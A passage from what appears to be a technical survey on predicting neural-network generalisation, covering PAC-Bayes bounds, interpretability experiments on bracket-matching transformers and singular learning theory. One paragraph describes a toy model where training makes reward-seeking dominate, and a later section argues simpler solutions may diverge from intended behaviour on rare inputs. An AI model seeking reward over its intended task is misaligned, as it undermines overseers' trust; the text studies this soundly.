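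In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations to prove bounds on the performance of one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest number in a list. Proofs that used more of the mechanism took less computation, and the tightness of the bound could be used to measure how faithful an explanation was. They could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the head copies. The proofs also gave them no new kind of insight into the networks.

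The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every explanation simplifies the weights and leaves small remainders with no visible pattern. Suppose there are 100 remainders, each of which moves a logit up or down by 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1, so the network answers correctly. A proof that doesn't track the directions has to allow for all 100 pointing the wrong way, which adds up to 1, so it can't guarantee the answer. In a deep network, these allowances also grow from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would give up the strict guarantee. ARC's mechanistic estimates take a similar approach.

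## Does a known mechanism predict behaviour on new inputs?

A compact proof about a small network covers every input the network can receive. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so predictions about new ones have to be based on inputs people have already tried. Statistical learning theory provides guarantees about new inputs that don't depend on the mechanism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability describe the mechanism, but they usually test the description on familiar inputs.

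### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A trained classifier usually has a higher error rate on new examples than on its training examples, because training selected it for doing well on those examples. The difference is called the generalisation gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes how classical theory bounds this gap using uniform convergence. The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

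Write $L_S(h)$ for the error rate of classifier $h$ on the training sample and $L_{\mathcal D}(h)$ for its error rate on new examples. If training chooses from a finite set $\mathcal H$ of classifiers and sees $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_S(h)-L_{\mathcal D}(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H.$$

The bound has to hold for all the classifiers at once, because nobody knows in advance which one training will produce. A single classifier is unlikely to do well on the sample by luck, but with enough classifiers, some probably will. With 1,000 classifiers, 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has so many possible settings that the bound rises to about 1,900 percentage points. Since an error rate can't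 exceed 100%, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but doesn't rule out any error rate.

Counting parameter settings is crude because many different settings give nearly the same classifier. Theorists use subtler measures of the capacity of a set of classifiers, meaning its flexibility in fitting data. The best known is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a uniform guarantee exists exactly when the capacity is finite, and that smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

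### Networks that can fit random labels

Subtler measures of capacity don't fix these bounds. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones, then trained image classifiers on it. An Inception-type network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it got 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and got 85.75% on the test set.

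The two runs used the same architecture, images, sample size and training method. A bound that depends only on these must be at least as large as the gap of about 90 points in the random-label run, so it is also that large for the network trained on true labels, whose actual gap was 14 points. Rademacher complexity, another common measure of capacity, is based on how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels, so it is close to its maximum for these networks.

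Zhang and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet, a larger set of images, where a network learned 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only $2n+d$ parameters to fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than their networks had.

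Regularisation, which is meant to keep a flexible network from using its full capacity, made only a small improvement. Weight decay and random cropping of the images together raised test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. Most of the networks could still fit random labels with weight decay switched on, though AlexNet could not.

### Bounds that depend on the solution

A useful bound has to distinguish the network that learned real labels from the one that memorised random ones. PAC-Bayes bounds can do this, because they depend on the solution that training found as well as on the set it came from. Someone first fixes a prior $P$ over classifiers without looking at the data. After training, they choose a distribution $Q$ concentrated on the solution. In PAC-Bayes work $Q$ is called a posterior, but it need not come from Bayes' rule. A common version of the bound is

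$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_{\mathcal D}(h)] \le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The price of a solution is its distance from the prior, whatever the size of the network.

Suppose the prior favours classifiers with short descriptions, giving one with a $k$-bit description a probability of about $2^{-k}$. If the network trained on true labels can be compressed to 10,000 bits without changing its predictions, the limit on the gap is about 26 percentage points for 50,000 training examples. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs at least about 166,000 bits, because its description has to contain the labels. Its limit is above 100 points, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing about new images.

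*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of large models are still vacuous, and that more informative priors can tighten them. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the option of centring the prior on the model as it was before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes little, the distance from the prior is small, which tightens the bound. The guarantee then concerns what fine-tuning added and takes the original model as given.

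Many researchers think gradient descent has a built-in bias towards simple solutions, which would explain why it finds a good one when many others fit the data equally well. This has some support in simple cases. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples, reaches a solution with small weights. They add that this doesn't explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

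Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the step from "simple" to "generalises well". The classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole set of classifiers. The newer accounts are about properties of one solution, such as small weights or a short description, and in their view no theorem connects those properties to good generalisation. A PAC-Bayes bound does give such a connection, but only relative to a prior, and under another prior a different network would count as simple. (Singular learning theory has its own measure of simplicity, the learning coefficient, which it derives from the shape of the loss.)

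Even a perfectly tight bound would not identify the algorithm a network uses, because clock and pizza networks can both add numbers correctly and a guarantee of high accuracy would hold for either. The guarantee also applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which applies these bounds to language models that evaluate other outputs, also assumes independent samples from one distribution. If two rules agree on every input from that distribution but disagree elsewhere, no such bound can show which one a network has learned.

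### A circuit can be right and still not be in charge

Mechanistic interpretability ought to help here, since two such rules would need different computations. But an explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs only if it includes whatever the network uses on them. Suppose a known circuit adds 5 to the logit of the right answer on every familiar input. Another part of the network is inactive on those inputs, but adds 8 to the logit of a wrong answer when the input has some unfamiliar property. Ablating that part on familiar inputs changes nothing, so a researcher would leave it out of the explanation. The prediction would then fail on inputs with the unfamiliar property, even if the account of the known circuit were correct.

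*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites mixed evidence on whether a known mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs. In several studies, features that affected a model's behaviour on one dataset didn't do so on another. But Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account of a mechanism by using the model's attention patterns to construct an input that would mislead it. Huang and colleagues found that features that causally affected a model's behaviour on familiar data predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that didn't.

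### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues wanted to test such predictions on many networks whose behaviour they could classify exactly. They trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, using training data consistent with both of two rules. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones, reading from the left.

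| String | Equal counts | Correct nesting | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | True | True | training |
| `((()` | False | False | training |
| `))((` | True | False | the out-of-distribution test |

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither. The test set had 1,000 strings like the last one in the table. Li and colleagues grade answers on the test set by the nesting rule, so a model that counts brackets scores 0% and a model that checks nesting scores 100%.

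The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. For each combination, they tried five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training.

The models diverged on the out-of-distribution strings. Sixty-six scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had a single layer. Twenty-eight scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers, though only three models followed the nesting rule on every string. Many others scored in between. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 points. A theory based only on the architecture, the data and the training settings could therefore give at best the probability that a model learns each rule.

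Eighteen models instead called a new string true if it began with an opening bracket. This rule would mislabel half the false strings in the training data, but the models were almost perfect on such data, so they must have used another method there. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is a leftover from early training, which the models had learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. Such a leftover would be much like the silent part in the example above. All 18 models had one layer and no weight decay, while every one-layer model with weight decay followed the equal-count rule. This fits the idea that weight decay removes leftovers.

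The results also make it harder to explain generalisation by a general preference for simplicity. Weight decay moved models with one or three layers towards counting, but models with two layers towards nesting. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler depends on the network. (Changing the training data is another way to influence the choice.)

### Predicting the rule from attention

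To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked only at its attention on familiar strings. They checked whether, from the final position, where the model gives its answer, a head attended differently to positions that break the nesting rule. In `))((`, the number of opening brackets minus closing ones runs −1, −2, −1, 0, so the first three positions break the rule and the last does not.

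They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Most such heads were of two kinds. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations if the string ends on one, and more to the other positions if it doesn't. On `))((`, a violation-detecting head would attend more to the first three brackets, and a sign-matching head would attend more to the last one.

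Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings, which means they leaned towards the nesting rule. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a model learns, so the heads might add no information beyond the training settings. Li and colleagues checked this by predicting the behaviour of held-out models. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, and 0.5 is chance.

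| Information used for the prediction | Held-out models, familiar settings | Held-out models, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the combination of depth and weight decay was familiar, those settings were enough to predict a model's behaviour. Attention became useful when the combination was new, because the settings then predicted almost nothing. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight and how much attention falls on the end of the string, predicted at least as well as the hierarchical heads, even though they made no use of the nesting rule. A person can understand why a hierarchical head might go with nesting, but this understanding did not make the predictions more accurate.

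### A head that predicts a rule and works against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network intact. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On unfamiliar strings the effects were often large, and correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on familiar ones. Running the ablation on familiar strings alone would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

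Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the nesting rule after the ablation, as expected if those heads help carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads became better at it, so those heads seemed to be suppressing the rule, even though they were about as strongly associated with nesting as the violation-detecting heads. Ablating one head at a time, or substituting average attention patterns, gave the same result.

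This result depends on how Li and colleagues sort the heads. The suppression appears when they sort by attention on the unfamiliar strings. When they sort by attention on familiar strings, the only data someone making a forecast would have, ablation tends to lower the nesting score for both kinds of head. The two methods produce different groups because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings favour violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns used for the actual forecasts did so.

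A plausible reason for the suppression is that, in training, every string that ends with equal counts is correctly nested. The counts are also equal at the end of `))((`, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions without violations, as it would for a properly nested string. This could push the model towards "true". Li and colleagues offer two more general conjectures, that the heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

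### Questions in English

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, these are the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

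Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had one. Of those 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on the unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the models that favoured the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 67% of all the models favoured the rule, so finding such a head raised the probability only from about 67% to 76%. But the models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings can't explain the association.

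Ablating the heads changed accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on the familiar ones at 100%. The ablations therefore gave no evidence that these heads supported or suppressed the rule. Other parts of the network may have compensated, as backup heads do in GPT-2.

### Prediction without explanation

Li and colleagues propose judging interpretations by how well they predict behaviour on unseen inputs, even if the internal patterns they describe don't cause that behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. A doctor could use that link to anticipate a patient's needs, even though hair colour doesn't cause the response.

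A correlation of this kind requires many comparable models. Li and colleagues had hundreds, knew which rules the models might learn, and could check how each one behaved. Someone with one large language model has no such population and often can't list the rules it might follow. The correlation also weakened under new training settings, which a developer's next model will usually have. An account of the mechanism doesn't require many models, and it can suggest ways to change the behaviour. But it must include the parts that become important on unfamiliar inputs, and ablations on familiar inputs can miss those parts.

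Another way to predict behaviour is to study the training process, without describing circuits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, does this for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use these measurements to test arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework in experiments on different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* presents a separate toy model of one trait, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward. In the toy model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare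 at the start. Before training a model, developers could use such a theory to decide which traits to look for, but they would still have to look inside the network to find out which components produce a trait.

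## How does singular learning theory rank competing solutions?

In Li and colleagues' bracket experiments, which rule counts as simpler seemed to depend on the network. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian inference, has a measure of simplicity that also depends on the network. It is based on how much of the parameter space around a solution does almost as well as the solution itself.

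### Where classical statistics breaks down

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix,

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)^\top\big],$$

must be positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the predictions, and "positive definite" means that a small step in any direction alters them. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model concentrates in a bell-shaped peak around a single best parameter. Much of classical statistics relies on that peak.

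Neural networks meet neither condition. Exchanging two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, gives different parameters but the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor also leaves the function unchanged, so there is a curve of equivalent parameters. A small step along this curve doesn't alter the predictions, which makes the Fisher matrix degenerate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

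Two parameters are enough to see the problem. Suppose a model predicts a number as $u+v$ plus bell-shaped noise of variance 1, and the true average is 0. Its Fisher matrix is

$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives zero for the direction $(1,-1)$, because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount changes nothing. The best parameters form the line $u+v=0$. However much data arrive, the posterior stays spread along this line and never shrinks to a peak.

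### Complexity as a volume

Watanabe's theory replaces the number of parameters with a rate at which volume shrinks. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected loss on new data, $\theta^*$ a local minimum of it, and $V(\varepsilon)$ the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds $L(\theta^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

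The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the solution, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. When $m=1$ there is no logarithm, and halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. This factor is about a million for $\lambda=20$ and about 34 million for $\lambda=25$. It therefore takes $\lambda$ extra bits to specify a parameter whose excess loss is half as large. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler because its weights can be less precise.

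For simple loss functions one can work out the volume directly:

| Excess loss | Parameters within $\varepsilon$ | Volume | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w$ between $\pm\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $u^2+v^2$ | a disc of radius $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip along a line | proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | $w$ between $\pm\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
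| $u^2v^2$, with $u$ and $v$ from −1 to 1 | a cross along both axes | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}(1+\tfrac12\log 1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2, with $m=2$ |

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so each direction contributes a factor of $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda=d/2$. The loss $(u+v)^2$ has two parameters, but its best parameters form a line and the region of good parameters can shrink only across that line, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. The loss $w^4$ has a single best parameter, but it is so flat around that point that $\lambda$ is below 1/2. The last loss belongs to a tiny linear network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$ when the right answer is always 0. The logarithm comes from the point where the two lines of best parameters cross.

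Most loss functions are too complicated for this. A theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that one can always change coordinates, piece by piece, so that the excess loss becomes a product of powers $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the volume element picks up a factor $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$, apart from positive factors that don't affect the exponent. The coefficient is then the smallest value of

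$$\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

over all pieces and coordinates. For $u^2+v^2$, setting $u=r$ and $v=rs$ turns the loss into $r^2(1+s^2)$ and the area element into $r\,dr\,ds$. So $k=1$ and $h=1$ for $r$, and $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$, as for the disc.

Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Curvature-based measures of flatness don't have this property, because rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron can make a minimum look much sharper without changing the function.

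### From volume to free energy

The posterior weight of a region $U$ around $\theta^*$, before normalisation, and the region's free energy are

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U).$$

A rough argument connects the free energy to the volume law. A parameter with excess loss $\varepsilon$ has a likelihood lower by a factor of about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so only parameters with an excess loss below roughly $1/n$ contribute much. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Hence $Z_n(U)\approx e^{-nL_n(\theta^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$, and

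$$F_n(U)\approx nL_n(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n.$$

Watanabe proved this under technical conditions, with a further term $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The one-parameter examples agree with the formula. The integral of $e^{-nw^2}$ is $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, whose negative logarithm is $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant, and the same calculation for $w^4$ gives $\tfrac14\log n$ plus a constant. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the formula as a far-reaching generalisation of the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss as quadratic around one minimum. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), each parameter in a regular model adds $\tfrac12\log n$. In a singular model, $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$ and can be far smaller.

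The formula also connects simplicity to prediction. Adding one more example raises the free energy by the loss on that example of a Bayesian predictor that averages over the region. On average, this loss is about $L(\theta^*)+\lambda/n$. With $\lambda=20$ and a million examples, the predictor's loss is only about 0.00002 higher than that of the best parameter. Like the bounds of classical theory, this result applies only to new examples from the training distribution.

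### When two solutions compete

Take two regions, $A$ and $B$, around different solutions. Subtracting their free energies gives the logarithm of the posterior odds:

$$\log\frac{p_n(A)}{p_n(B)}\approx n\,(L_B-L_A)+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses of the two solutions on the $n$ examples. Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models. Here the same calculation chooses between regions of a single model, which is why researchers call it internal model selection.

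If the losses are equal, the ranking depends only on the coefficients. With $\lambda_A=20$, $\lambda_B=25$ and a million examples, the natural logarithm of the odds is $5\times13.8\approx69$, so the odds are about $10^{30}$ to 1 in favor of A, the simpler solution.

A loss gap changes the picture. Suppose a shortcut works on almost all inputs, but on one in 5,000 it pays 5 nats more than a more complex solution. Its average loss is then higher by 0.001. If its coefficient is lower by 10, its advantage is $10\log n-0.001n$ nats:

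| Examples | Advantage of the shortcut, in nats |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82 |
| 50,000 | 58 |
| 110,000 | 6 |
| 125,000 | −8 |
| 200,000 | −78 |

The preference switches from the shortcut to the more accurate solution where $n/\log n=10{,}000$, near $n=117{,}000$. Before that point, the shortcut has most of the posterior probability because the total extra loss from the rare inputs on which it fails is still smaller than the penalty for the accurate solution's extra complexity.

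The odds go from about 440 to 1 for the shortcut at 110,000 examples to about 2,000 to 1 against it at 125,000. The amount of data has grown by only 14%, but nearly all the probability has moved to a different region of parameter space. This is what makes it a phase transition. The free energy of the whole model is roughly the lower of the two regional free energies, so where the two curves cross, its slope changes abruptly. (Physicists describe freezing by a similar crossing of free energies, with temperature in place of $n$.)

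### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula becomes exact only as $n$ grows without limit, and the terms it drops can be large. Suppose that in the example with 69 nats, the loss around the simpler solution rises quadratically in 40 directions. If it rose about 32 times as steeply in each of them, $\lambda$ would still be 20, but the free energy would increase by $20\log 32\approx69$ nats, erasing the simpler solution's advantage. More data would eventually restore it, but $n$ might have to be enormous. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply the theory to computer programs. They expect such lower-order terms to matter there, so they treat $\lambda$ as only a starting point.

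The theorem also holds the network fixed while $n$ grows. Zhang and colleagues' image classifier is a long way from this limit, because it has far more parameters than training examples. Some of the theorem's technical conditions are also doubtful. One implies that all the best parameters make the same predictions. This is automatically true if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. Another condition requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. ReLU networks break this condition because a ReLU has a corner at zero.

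### Why the geometry might reflect the algorithm

Two solutions that make identical predictions have the same likelihood on every data set. But the posterior weight of the region around a solution also depends on how predictions change within that region, which can depend on how the solution works. Murfet and Troiani make this connection precise for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A table of rules specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

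They replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. Ordinary programs then become corner points of a continuous space, and a small step away from a corner means that the computer running the program occasionally misreads an entry. Suppose each misreading has a probability of about $w$. If a single one can spoil the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is of order $w$. If the program can recover from any single misreading, a wrong answer takes at least two, with a probability of order $w^2$. In Murfet and Troiani's model the excess loss grows as the square of this probability, so it grows as $w^2$ for the fragile program but only as $w^4$ for the robust one. As the one-parameter examples showed, this lowers $\lambda$. If a program corrects up to $C$ errors of certain permitted kinds, which span $d_J$ directions, then

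$$\lambda_J\le\frac{d_J}{2(C+1)}.$$

The bound applies to the model in which only those errors can occur. It doesn't limit $\lambda$ in the full parameter space, where a misreading in the last step can always make the answer wrong.

Murfet and Troiani also worked through a machine that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. Its table has six rules, and its parameter space has 30 dimensions. They considered two steps of the machine on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. To second order, the loss rises in only four of the 30 directions. In 24 directions, a single misreading never affects the answer. For example, it doesn't matter what the machine writes on the tape when it finds an A, because from then on it accepts whatever it reads. If only those 24 kinds of error can occur, the bound gives a coefficient of at most 6, compared with 12 for a regular model. In the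 other two flat directions, changes to different entries cancel each other, although these combinations would need negative probabilities.

The loss also reflects other aspects of a program. If the program handles two kinds of input by separate routes, errors on one route don't interact with errors on the other, so the matrix of second derivatives of the loss contains blocks of zeros. Murfet and Troiani use the name structural Bayesianism for the view that the posterior contains information about the internal structure of algorithms and can favour one structure over another that produces the same outputs. They give worked examples for Turing machines, but the view remains a hypothesis for neural networks.

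Their geometry depends on both the program and the machine that runs it. If a machine recognised part of a program and looked up the result, the internal structure of that part would not affect the geometry. Murfet and Troiani accept this and don't expect an algorithm to have one true geometry. In a neural network, the architecture acts as the machine. The coefficient can therefore rank two solutions within one architecture, but the same two algorithms might rank the other way round in another. This would be compatible with the bracket experiments, in which weight decay favoured counting at some depths and nesting at others. The coefficient also can't identify an algorithm, because very different algorithms may have the same $\lambda$.

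### From data to structure to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* uses internal model selection in an argument about AI alignment. Developers influence a model's behaviour mostly through data, including the examples and human preferences they use in fine-tuning. The data determine the loss and its geometry, which influence what structure develops inside the model. That structure determines how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Developers therefore control behaviour only indirectly, through steps that nobody understands well.

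Even if the intended behaviour is the only one with the lowest possible loss, a simpler solution that departs from it on rare inputs, like the shortcut in the table, can have more posterior probability. Enough data would rule this out. With a coefficient gap of 10 and 10,000 examples, the simpler solution is favoured as long as its loss is higher by less than about 0.009. With a trillion examples, the limit is about $3\times10^{-10}$. For a model trained on that much data, the simpler solution can be favoured only if the gap in complexity is much larger or the data hardly ever test the difference in behaviour. The second possibility is plausible, because some of the situations that matter most for safety are rare or absent in training data.

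Machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of this kind, so one could object that it doesn't need one. *You Are What You Eat* compares this progress with that of steam engines, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The analogy gives a reason to want a theory, but no evidence that singular learning theory describes trained networks.

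### Networks are trained, not sampled

The free-energy formula describes a posterior, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to prefer singular solutions. It adds that the theory concerns the expected loss as the sample grows, while SGD follows the loss on one fixed sample.

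There is a partial link between the two. Langevin dynamics, a model of random motion from physics, combines downhill steps with random kicks:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(\theta_t)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh bell-shaped noise. With small steps and enough time, it visits parameters in proportion to $e^{-U(\theta)}$. If $U=nL_n-\log\varphi$, this is the posterior. SGD also moves downhill with noise, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate ends up bouncing around a minimum, and that one can tune it to approximate a posterior.

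According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), an exact match would also require the gradient noise to be the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes the weaker assumptions that steps are small, batches are much smaller than the data set, and noise changes slowly from place to place. Even then, SGD's movement around one minimum gives no information about the odds between two separate minima. To reproduce those odds, SGD would have to cross between the minima many times, which could take far longer than any real training run.

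Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the outcomes of SGD and Bayesian sampling instead of the processes. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times on 10,000 images, from different starting weights, to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about $1.3\times10^{30}$ ways. They then estimated the Bayesian probability of each labelling, which is how often it would occur if one drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data.

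The same few dozen labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Each one's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average labelling had a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. The labellings found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, data sets and variants of SGD, and the agreement became closer with more training data. They conclude that the bias towards simple functions comes mainly from the network itself, and that SGD has only a secondary effect.

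The agreement was much weaker when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The shared labellings still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The trained networks also made more errors (13.4%, against 5.8% for the Bayesian samples). Training settings also mattered. With one version of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

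A more basic limitation for singular learning theory is that the experiment can't show whether SGD chooses between algorithms as the posterior would. Mingard and colleagues identified each function only by its outputs on at most 100 test inputs, so two networks that use different algorithms but give the same outputs count as one function. They also calculated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

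Later work has mostly tested a related idea, the volume hypothesis. It holds that among the parameters that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume, so that almost any search would find them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the learning coefficient comes from a similar line of thought. The results are mixed:

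- *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) found that widening a network did not harm randomly sampled networks but significantly improved those trained by SGD. Adding depth made both generalise worse.
- *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved, in simple settings, that the hypothesis fails for networks that are wide compared with their depth and holds for networks that are deep compared with their width.
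- Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks with binary weights and found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments disagreed because they used very different amounts of data. This fits the closer agreement that Mingard and colleagues saw on larger training sets, and it makes the Bayesian picture more credible for large data sets. But these experiments measure how well networks generalise, not which algorithm they use.

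More direct evidence comes from networks whose competing solutions are known. *You Are What You Eat* describes an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their prompt. During training, the transformers first approached a generalising solution with a lower estimated learning coefficient, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. This matches how the posterior would shift as $n$ grows if the number of training steps stands in for the number of training examples, but no theorem justifies that substitution.

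Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to change which rule the networks learn. They added strings to the bracket data that raised the estimated coefficient of the nesting rule but hardly affected that of the counting rule. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, whereas some had learned nesting on the original data. The theory had predicted the direction of this change, but the new strings may also have affected training in ways unrelated to the coefficient. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and *Math for AI safety* lists it as a central open question.

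Researchers can also use the coefficient without settling that question. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a small Bayesian model of its own, with a prior centred on that point:

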